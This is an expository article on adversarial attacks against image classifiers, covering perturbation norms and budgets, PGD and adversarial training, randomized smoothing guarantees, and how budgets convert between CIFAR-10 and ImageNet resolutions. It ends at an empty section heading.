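# Transfer of adversarial attacks across datasets and input resolutions

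## Attacks, budgets and datasets: the background

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier return a wrong label. Usually it is an ordinary photograph with a change so small that a person would barely notice it. An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds this change. Some researchers study attacks because they worry about real attackers. Others use them to measure how robust a classifier is, because attacks search for failures that random testing could miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing can easily miss a failure that happens once in a billion inputs.

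Much of this work uses images 32 pixels on a side. Researchers then run the same attacks on photographs 224 pixels wide, often with numerical settings tuned on the smaller images. These settings are of different kinds, and there is no reason to expect them all to work equally well on the larger images.

### The attack as a search problem

Write x for the original image, as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Call d the input dimension. Write y for the correct label, f for the classifier and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

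maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

which is essentially how Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set the problem out. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Loss is a stand-in here, since what the attacker wants is a wrong label, and a high loss usually brings one.

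The bars around δ stand for a norm, a way of measuring size, and four are in common use. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 size is the number of values that change. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. If each shifts by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, the ℓ∞ size is about 0.031, the ℓ2 size about 1.74, the ℓ1 size about 96 and the ℓ0 size 3,072. If only one value shifts, by 0.5, the first three sizes are all 0.5 and the ℓ0 size is 1. Which changes a budget permits therefore depends on its norm as well as its number. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 permits the second change and rules out the first, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does the opposite.

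An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The difference matters more when there are many labels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noted that an untargeted attack on a model with a thousand classes may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, so they also targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

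Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals, mainly its gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's score for each class, and in a decision-based attack, only the winning label. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a score-based attack typically starts from a correctly classified image and searches within the budget for a version that the model misclassifies. A decision-based attack instead starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

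### From one gradient step to adversarial training

The gradient of the loss shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), took one step with it: move every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their fast gradient sign method is cheap but weak. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and clipped the image back inside the budget after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard white-box attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, does nearly the same from a random starting point:

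xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(f(xₜ), y) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its sign. The attacker must choose α and the number of steps.

Adversarial training is a defence in which an attack alters the images during training and the network learns from the altered versions. The network's weights θ solve min over θ of E[max over δ of L], where the inner maximisation is the attack problem from above. Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. It labelled 95% of clean images correctly but none under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of clean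 images correctly and 45.8% under the same kind of attack.

That second figure is an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly no matter which change the attacker makes within the budget. Researchers can't compute it exactly for a large network, so they run an attack and count the images the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper limit, because a better attack could only lower the count. A badly chosen step size or too few steps will therefore make a model look more robust than it is. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn about this in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. Attack success rate gives the same information from the attacker's side. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy, which is about 48% for Mądry's network.

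### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: planes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 contains images of the same size in 100 classes. Both have an input dimension of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

The version of ImageNet that most of this research uses has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, so software first resizes and crops each one to the size the model expects. That is usually 224×224 pixels, for an input dimension of 150,528, but the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues attacked normally takes 299×299, or 268,203 values. The attack normally works on the image after this step, so two ImageNet models can face the same nominal budget on images of different dimensions. *RobustBench* (2020) accepts this and treats input resolution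 as one more design choice, though it acknowledges that the attacker's search space is then not fully comparable between models.

ImageNet images at 224×224 have sides 7 times as long as CIFAR-10 images (the resolution ratio, k) and contain 49 times as many values. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, and the subjects, the training set and usually the network differ too. If an attack behaves differently on the two datasets, the pixel count is therefore only one possible cause. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 helps a little, because they have different classes but the same resolution.

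### Why attacks start on small images

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computing as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues reported that seven-step training on CIFAR-10 takes about four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). For ImageNet, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan and colleagues used 53 machines in parallel, three of them spares, and another group used 128 GPUs.

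Faster methods soon followed, but robust training still took much longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Shafahi's team cut the ImageNet time to two days on four GPUs by reusing gradients that training already computes. Wong, Rice and Kolter, in *Fast is better than free* (2020), returned to single-step attacks with a random start and trained a robust CIFAR-10 network in 6 minutes and a robust ImageNet network in 12 hours. The ImageNet network took 120 times as long, even though the perturbation budget it had to resist was only a quarter as large.

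Testing also takes a lot of computation. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, too many for the more compute-intensive attacks, so the *RobustBench* team randomly selected a fixed set of 5,000 for everyone to use. Having many classes can make an attack impractical even when the number of pixels doesn't. One attack that Croce and Hein used needs a separate gradient for every class score at every step. This is manageable with ten classes, but with 100 or 1,000 it takes prohibitive amounts of time and memory, so they had to switch to a version that considers one target class at a time.

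These figures are from 2017 to 2020, but they led to research habits that lasted. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that work on the details of adversarial training had still concentrated on small datasets like CIFAR-10, and that some of the resulting advice failed on ImageNet.

### The customary budgets and where they came from

A few budgets turn up again and again.

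| Norm | Dataset | Budget | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues; Croce and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | 4/255 | Croce and Hein; Croce and colleagues |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Croce and Hein; Croce and colleagues |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 2 | Singh and colleagues |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 3 | Croce and Hein |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 8/255 goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 with a total budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect what looks similar to a person, but their main text gives no particular reason for choosing 8 over 6 or 10. The number had not settled a year later, when Tsipras, Mądry and colleagues used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.314, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

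ImageNet's ℓ∞ budget has varied more. The first demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used an ε of .007, which was simply the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network had rescaled its input (1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale). Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 16/255, on the grounds that people see such a change as slight noise, if they see it at all. Later budgets were smaller. Tsipras and colleagues trained at 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on a reduced version of ImageNet. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) takes 4/255 from *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Croce and Hein used the same budget to test a network that Engstrom and colleagues had released in 2019, and RobustBench then fixed it for its ranking.

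The ImageNet budget probably fell because researchers began comparing defended models. An undefended ImageNet network fails at almost any budget: in the tests of Kurakin and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method halved accuracy at 2/255 and did little more damage at 32/255. To compare defences, researchers needed a budget at which defended networks kept some accuracy. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reports that robust ImageNet models withstand a smaller ε than models for simpler datasets, and its own ImageNet model kept roughly 27% accuracy at 5/255. RobustBench says that its thresholds come from the literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. That requirement cannot explain the choice of 4/255, because by Kurakin's account 16/255 already met it. The smaller ImageNet budget seems to reflect what defences could withstand around 2019, not a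 conversion of the CIFAR-10 budget to larger pictures. Singh and colleagues have since trained ImageNet models for 8/255 too.

The origins of the ℓ2 budgets are less well documented. Croce and Hein tested five models from 2019 and 2020 that share the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but they do not argue for that value. For ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues connect a radius of 3 with the 2019 work of Cohen and colleagues, which gave a mathematical guarantee of 12% accuracy at that distance. Shafahi and colleagues add that this radius corresponds to roughly 2/255 in ℓ∞ terms, which would make it about half the 4/255 budget beside it in the table. Singh and colleagues test at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75 without deriving either.

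This matters mainly because researchers often do not report results over a range of budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counts 22 papers on the subject at three leading conferences, 12 of which give results for only one budget, and shows that a comparison between models may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller budget. In 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* still described perturbation sizes as "chosen arbitrarily for each dataset".

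### What can carry over from one dataset to another

Someone who moves an attack from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet may reuse the budget, the attack settings or a learned attack policy. The budget is part of the test's rules. Settings are numbers the attacker fixes beforehand, such as a step size or a limit on queries to the model. A learned policy is a trained rule that picks the next move from what has happened so far. Reusing any of these differs from a "transfer attack" in the literature, in which an attacker makes an adversarial image against one model and then tries the same image on another.

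Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, build on Square Attack, a score-based attack that recolours random square patches and keeps the ones that help. Square Attack's designers chose the patch-size settings by hand: by default, the first patch covers 30% of the image on CIFAR-10, and later patches shrink on a fixed timetable. Yatsura and colleagues replaced the timetable with a small neural network that sets the next patch size based on how many queries the attack has used and how often recent patches have raised the loss. They trained this network on CIFAR-10 and then used it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The budget is separate from both the timetable and the network, and could be changed from 8/255 to 4/255 without altering either.

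Attack settings cannot always be chosen separately from the budget. PGD with a step size of 2/255 needs four steps to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget but only two to reach the edge of a 4/255 budget, so the same step size gives a coarser search when the budget shrinks. Kurakin and colleagues tied the number of steps to the budget. They kept the step size at 1/255 and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, with ε in units of 1/255, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. With a rule like that, the formula carries over to the new dataset, and the budget used there determines the number of steps.

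## Converting a perturbation budget from one resolution to another

When a researcher moves an attack from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the right budget for the larger images depends on what should stay the same. It could be the change per pixel, how visible the changes are to people, or how hard the attacker's task is. Visibility is closer to the purpose of a budget than change per pixel is, since an attacked photograph of a frog should still look like a frog. For an ℓ2 budget, the three choices can give values that differ by a factor of seven.

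### Equal change per pixel

Suppose someone enlarges a small image by repeating every pixel k times across and k times down. A perturbation δ of the small image grows in the same way, and each of its values now appears k² times. The largest single change is the same as before, so the ℓ∞ size stays fixed. The other sizes add something up over all the values, so they grow:

ℓ2: √(k² · Σ δᵢ²) = k · ‖δ‖₂

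ℓ1: k² · Σ |δᵢ| = k² · ‖δ‖₁

ℓ0: k² times as many changed values

The mean squared error (MSE) of a perturbation is its squared ℓ2 size divided by the input dimension d. Both grow by a factor of k², so the MSE stays the same. So does its square root, the typical change per value.

The ℓ∞ budget therefore stays the same, the ℓ2 budget scales by k, and the ℓ1 and ℓ0 budgets scale by k². From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at 224×224, k is 7. Here is the rule applied to a perturbation that shifts every value by 8/255, the most that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

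| Norm | Grows by | Size on CIFAR-10 | Size on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | k = 7 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ1 | k² = 49 | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| ℓ0 | k² = 49 | 3,072 | 150,528 |

By the same rule, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 becomes 3.5 on ImageNet. The factor k also equals the square root of the ratio between the two input dimensions, and this form is safer when the number of colour channels changes. A greyscale image has a third as many values as a colour image of the same width and height, so the same change per value has an ℓ2 norm smaller by a factor of √3.

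The usual ImageNet budgets are smaller than the conversion rule gives. The ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is half the converted value of 8/255. The ℓ2 budget of 2 is 57% of the converted value of 3.5. It allows a typical change of 1.3/255 per value, compared with 2.3/255 for the CIFAR-10 budget, and a third of the MSE. The larger ℓ2 budget of 3 is closer, at about 2.0/255 per value. So if ImageNet models do worse than CIFAR-10 models at the usual budgets, a larger budget per pixel cannot be the reason.

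An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet lets an attacker change each value only half as much as a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. However, the ImageNet budget permits changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1, which is 3.5 times the 1.74 permitted on CIFAR-10. Comparing ℓ2 sizes directly can therefore give the misleading impression that the ImageNet attacker has far more room.

The rule also matters within ImageNet, where models differ in input size. Going from 224×224 to the 299×299 input of Inception v3 multiplies the side length by 1.33, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 on the smaller input corresponds to 2.67 on the larger one. Testing two ImageNet models at the same ℓ2 budget may therefore allow different changes per pixel, which does not happen with a shared ℓ∞ budget.

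An ℓ2 budget limits only the total size of a change, so the attacker can choose how to distribute it across the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 size of 1 could change one pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The original budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is too small to switch even one value from 0 to 1, but the converted budget of 3.5 on ImageNet is enough to switch twelve. The converted budget allows an enlarged copy of every change permitted on CIFAR-10, but it also allows many changes that are not enlarged copies.

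### Two classifiers that shrink their input

The equal-change rule is based only on the image, not the classifier. Two hypothetical classifiers illustrate how much this omission matters. The calculations for both are derived here from first principles rather than taken from the literature, although Cohen and colleagues proved a result closely related to the first.

Both classifiers take a large image, shrink it by a factor of k and pass the small version to the same network f. Let η be the smallest change to the small image, measured in ℓ2 norm, that fools f. The attacker must find a change δ to the large image that becomes η after shrinking.

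The first classifier replaces each k×k block of pixels with its average. To move the average of block j by ηⱼ, the attacker must make changes within the block that add up to k²ηⱼ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a minimum cost:

Σ δᵢ² ≥ (Σ δᵢ)² / k² = k² ηⱼ²

The attacker reaches this minimum by shifting every pixel in a block by the same amount, ηⱼ. Summing over the blocks gives ‖δ‖₂ = k‖η‖₂. The smallest successful ℓ2 change is therefore k times as large as at the lower resolution, while its MSE is the same. For example, if the smallest successful change is 0.5 at 32×32, it is 3.5 at 224×224. The true figure can be slightly higher because pixels that are already nearly black or white may not be able to shift as far as the rest of their block.

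The second classifier keeps only one pixel from each block. The attacker needs to change only those pixels, exactly as in the small image, so ‖δ‖₂ = ‖η‖₂. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 still works at 224×224. Because the image has 49 times as many values, the MSE falls from 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the typical change per value falls from 2.3/255 to 0.33/255.

| Smallest successful change | Classifier averages each block | Classifier keeps one pixel per block |
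|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ size | same | same |
| ℓ2 size | k times larger | same |
| ℓ1 size | k² times larger | same |
| MSE | same | k² times smaller |

The ℓ∞ size is the same in both columns because a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to 1 cannot change by ηⱼ unless at least one of its pixels changes by at least |ηⱼ|. The ℓ2 size depends much more on the weights. With weights wᵢ, the smallest ℓ2 change that moves one output by ηⱼ is |ηⱼ| / √(Σ wᵢ²), which ranges from |ηⱼ| when one pixel has all the weight to k|ηⱼ| when all pixels have equal weight. A resizing program that averages only the four pixels nearest to each sampling point would give a factor of 2, however large k is.

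Trained networks do neither of these things exactly. They may also use fine detail that a small image does not contain, and an attacker who exploits that detail might succeed with an even smaller change than the second calculation gives. Still, the two cases help interpret ℓ2 distances measured at different resolutions. The distance should grow in proportion to k if the network pools the extra pixels, and stay level if the network relies mostly on a small share of the pixels.

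A defender with a robust 32×32 classifier can also use it on 224×224 versions of the same photographs by first averaging them down to 32×32, with no loss of robustness per pixel. This works well for enlarged CIFAR-10 images but would work poorly for ImageNet, where a 32×32 thumbnail may no longer show which of a thousand classes the photograph belongs to.

### Larger images and random noise

Cohen and colleagues ran into the conversion problem while working on guarantees. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, asks an ordinary classifier to label each copy and returns the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) receive that label, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

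R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, the certified radius R is 0.58. In practice the program can only estimate p, so it uses a cautious lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies.

The input dimension does not appear in this formula. Cohen's team recognised that this might count against their method, because a fixed ℓ2 radius is a less impressive guarantee for a 224×224 image than for a 56×56 one. They argued that larger images tolerate more noise, and illustrated this with a photograph of a hummingbird at both sizes with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but hard to make out in the small one. A defender with larger images can therefore use a larger σ, and R rises in proportion.

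They also proved a version of this for images whose resolutions differ by a factor of two. If a classifier first averages each 2×2 square, noise with standard deviation 2σ on the large image becomes noise with standard deviation σ on the small one. The network therefore receives the same input as before, and the certified radius doubles. With k×k squares, the same argument gives a factor of k, which matches the averaging case above.

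Their experiments on real datasets suggest a much smaller gain. The table shows the share of test images they both classified correctly and certified at each radius, using the best noise level they tried.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 29% |
| 2.0 | not listed | 19% |
| 3.0 | not listed | 12% |

At equal ℓ2 radii, accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, despite ImageNet's many more classes, but at equal change per pixel it is far lower. The CIFAR-10 figure of 43% at a radius of 0.5 should be compared with ImageNet at 3.5, and ImageNet accuracy is already down to 12% at 3.0. ImageNet accuracy reaches 43% somewhere between radii of 0.5 and 1.0, so the radius at that accuracy is less than 2 times as large as on CIFAR-10, whereas pure averaging would make it 7 times as large. The comparison is rough because the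 two datasets used different networks, the ImageNet figures rest on 500 test images, and the noise levels in the results stop at σ = 1.0 for both datasets, although the paper's own argument would favour larger values on ImageNet.

### Guarantees in high dimension

Later work examined ℓ∞ guarantees, which depend on the conversion between norms. An ℓ∞ change of size r can have an ℓ2 size of r√d, if every one of the d values moves by r. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of r with Cohen's formula therefore requires certifying an ℓ2 radius of r√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, √d grows by a factor of 7, so with the same σ and p, the certified ℓ∞ radius is seven times smaller.

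*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that changing the type of noise can't avoid the loss when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. For any ℓp norm with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise achieves this rate. With uniform noise, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

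In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result without assuming independent pixels. A guarantee that holds for every possible classifier requires noise that looks nearly the same after any permitted shift of the image. An ℓ∞ budget of ε permits shifts with an ℓ2 length on the order of ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise must be wide enough to hide all of them. Blum's team showed that the noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d for 99% of the values. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise would obscure the picture in a sufficiently large image.

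A larger σ could offset this. Kumar and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ radius stays constant if σ grows in proportion to √d while p stays the same, which is the same argument as Cohen's. Whether a classifier can cope with seven times as much noise when it gets 49 times as many pixels is an empirical question.

A perturbation budget can probably be converted between resolutions when the images are enlarged copies of the same originals. Blum and colleagues resized CIFAR-10 images to 32×32, 48×48 and 64×64 pixels and trained a network at each size. They raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and the ℓ2 radius used in training from 0.435 to 0.6525 and 0.87. These increases follow the equal-change rule with k equal to 1, 1.5 and 2. The starting radius of 0.435 is the ℓ2 size of a uniform 2/255 change on CIFAR-10. The three curves of certified ℓ∞ accuracy looked alike. However, enlarging a 32×32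 image adds pixels without adding detail, so the experiment is close to the averaging case, where the rule should hold anyway.

Kumar's team instead shrank CIFAR-10 to 16×16 and 8×8. With σ fixed at 0.12, the networks labelled noisy images more accurately at higher resolution. The improvement outweighed the dimension penalty, so even the certified radii for norms above ℓ2 grew with resolution. But when they compared the original CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 radius of the median image was barely larger on ImageNet, and the radii for higher norms fell almost as fast as the formula predicts for a constant p. Their explanation is that people collect high-resolution datasets for tasks that are too hard at low resolution, so the extra pixels mainly help to tell more classes apart and add little resistance to noise. Holding σ fixed is unfavourable to Cohen's argument, which was that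 σ should rise. But a classifier that could tolerate much more noise should also have had a higher p at the old σ, and p did not rise much.

Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. For ImageNet, the same guarantee needs an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, so Cohen's figure is at most 12%. Blum's team used a stronger training method, which accounts for part of the difference.

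Two other papers raise doubts about the ℓ2 case. One, *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), builds on a bound by Wu and colleagues for any noise distribution symmetric about zero. Under this bound, the certified ℓ2 radius is smaller than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. The paper concludes that ℓ2 guarantees diminish as d grows. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, however, the ball's radius also grows, because a typical noise sample has a length of about σ√d. The factors of √d cancel, leaving a ceiling of about 5σ at any resolution, which agrees with Cohen's formula. The bound tightens only if σ shrinks as d grows, so that the length of the noise grows more slowly than √d.

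The hummingbird example is also open to doubt. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) argues that although a noisy picture may look clearer to us at high resolution, a higher dimension also has many more directions in which noise can move an image away from anything resembling a natural photograph. The paper contrasts the length of the noise, about σ√d, with a certified radius of roughly 4σ at best. At σ = 0.25 on a 224×224 image, the noise has length about 97, while the certified radius is at best about 1. The paper describes these arguments as far from rigorous and acknowledges in a footnote that pooling can recover a factor that depends on dimension. Kumar's comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet is better evidence for the same pessimistic conclusion.

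### When a budget changes what people see

Whether the true label survives an attack is a question about people, and the most detailed answers come from CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. Three people labelled all 2,629 attacked test images that the model got wrong, then labelled the unattacked originals. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, they would give the original label to an average of 90.46% of the whole attacked test set.

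Some of those errors were bad guesses. To separate these from images that had lost their label, the team also had GPT-4 label the images, and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack made the image resemble a different class so closely that the model and most of the people chose the same wrong answer. The rest were too ambiguous to identify. When the team removed the invalid images from the benchmark, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%.

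This was a small study. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they checked only the images that one model misclassified, not the 7,371 it classified correctly. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the common description of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible.

According to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues), a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 does not change the label a person would give an image, 16/255 partly changes what some images seem to show, and 32/255 replaces the original class in many cases. The paper supports these claims with example images, not an experiment on human raters, so Bartoldson's count deserves more weight at 8/255.

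In the examples from Addepalli's team, the appearance of an image attacked at 16/255 depends heavily on the attack and the model it targeted. An attack on an ordinary model leaves a noisy picture of the original object, and so does Square Attack on an adversarially trained model. A gradient attack on the adversarially trained model produces something that looks partly like another animal. The team also found that the contrast of the original image affects whether an attack within a given budget can change its apparent class.

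When Addepalli and colleagues applied standard adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to contradictory training signals, because the network is trained to label an image a frog even when the perturbation has made it look partly like a deer.

The attacked model, not just resolution, may explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Kurakin's team thought that 16/255 on ImageNet looked like slight noise, while Addepalli's examples at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 begin to change class. However, Kurakin's team attacked an undefended network, and Addepalli's worst cases come from a defended one. High resolution also does not guarantee that an attack will fail to fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet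 pictures fooled people, more easily when the changes came from a robust network. They also cite an earlier study by Elsayed and colleagues, in which attacks on undefended models fooled people only if they had little time to look.

None of this shows how visibility changes with resolution, because Bartoldson's raters worked only with 32×32 images and Addepalli's scale is for CIFAR-10. A direct test would attack the same photographs at several resolutions, print them at the same size, and have people label them from a fixed distance.

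Simple arithmetic suggests what such a test might find. If a 32×32 image and a 224×224 image are printed at the same size, each pixel of the smaller image covers the same area as a 7×7 block of the larger one. Suppose an attack adds independent random noise to the larger image, and the viewer stands far enough back that each block blends together. The blended noise is a seventh as strong, so noise of 16/255 would look like 2.3/255. If the attack instead shifts whole blocks in the same direction, perhaps to draw the outline of a deer, blending does not weaken it. On this reasoning, an equally visible ℓ∞ budget for the larger image could be one to seven times the budget for the smaller image, depending on the pattern. If the viewer sees both images with pixels of the same physical size, the sevenfold allowance for random noise disappears.

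### How far the aims disagree

Setting budgets by difficulty means adjusting them until attacks on different datasets are about equally effective. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, did something similar for different kinds of attack on 224×224 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They set the minimum of each range so that a model trained against the attack would be about as accurate as an ordinary model. At the maximum, the attack had to either reduce accuracy substantially despite adversarial training or distort images enough to confuse people. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ranges were 1/255 to 32/255 for ℓ∞, 0.59 to 18.8 for ℓ2 and 37.5 to 2,400 for ℓ1. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 attack and an attack that bends the image both seemed stronger than they had in the full results.

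The same procedure could match budgets across resolutions, but a researcher who picks the ImageNet budget so that attacks succeed as often as on CIFAR-10 can no longer use the results to say which models are more robust. The matched budget would also change with every new defence. Kang's team mostly avoided these problems by reporting results over whole ranges of ε and drawing only conclusions that did not depend on exactly how the values were spaced.

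It is also hard to predict how resolution affects difficulty. At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, a larger image gives the attacker more values to change, so Singh and colleagues describe the attack as stronger at higher resolution. But they were surprised to find that their ImageNet models' robust accuracy improved when they increased the test resolution.

For the CIFAR-10 budget of ℓ2 = 0.5, the different aims lead to these budgets on ImageNet at 224×224:

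| What stays equal | ImageNet ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|
| Change per pixel | 3.5 |
| Difficulty, if the classifier averages blocks | 3.5 |
| Difficulty, if the classifier keeps one pixel per block | 0.5 |
| Difficulty, judged by Cohen's certified accuracy (43%) | between 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Visibility to people | depends on the pattern and the viewing size |

The customary values of 2 and 3 lie between the extremes and match none of the rows. For a comparison across datasets, equal change per pixel is the most practical starting point, because it requires no model or panel of raters and the arithmetic is easy to check. It does not guarantee the other two aims. Researchers who convert a budget this way still need to check that the attacked images' labels are correct, and testing a range of budgets around the converted value would show how much the conclusion depends on the rule.

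### A budget carried over to medical images

Choosing a budget is harder when the images are of a different kind. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks rely on patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Their five medical classification tasks covered images such as tissue slides, CT slices and breast ultrasound. They reduced the images from 64×64 to 32×32 and used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which they describe as common for image data, citing RobustBench.

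The customary ImageNet budget is 4/255. Under the equal-change rule, an ℓ∞ budget stays the same at every resolution, so 4/255 is a legitimate choice at 32×32, but it is half the budget normally used for CIFAR-10 models of the same input size. Mouton's adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) under AutoAttack at 4/255. These results are not directly comparable with CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

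Mouton and colleagues repeated the main experiment at 8/255. Adversarially trained models became slightly less accurate on clean images. Models trained only on the fragile patterns improved a little on some tasks and lost more on others, but stayed well above chance. The paper's main conclusion therefore holds when the budget is doubled. But the repeat measured accuracy on clean test images, so it doesn't show how far the 57–74% would fall under a stronger attack.

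Whether the perturbations are visible also remains an open question. Mouton's team argues that the altered training images would look unchanged to a trained radiologist, but reports no test with radiologists. Addepalli's finding about contrast is a reason for caution. A budget that leaves a photograph of a truck recognisable might hide a faint difference in tissue, and only a radiologist could tell whether it does.

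## What theory predicts as the number of pixels grows

Several groups have argued mathematically that attacks get easier as images get larger, even when the ℓ∞ budget stays at 8/255 per pixel. Some attribute this to how networks are built and trained, and others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A geometric limit would apply to every possible classifier, so changing a network's design or training would not remove it.

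### Many small changes that add up

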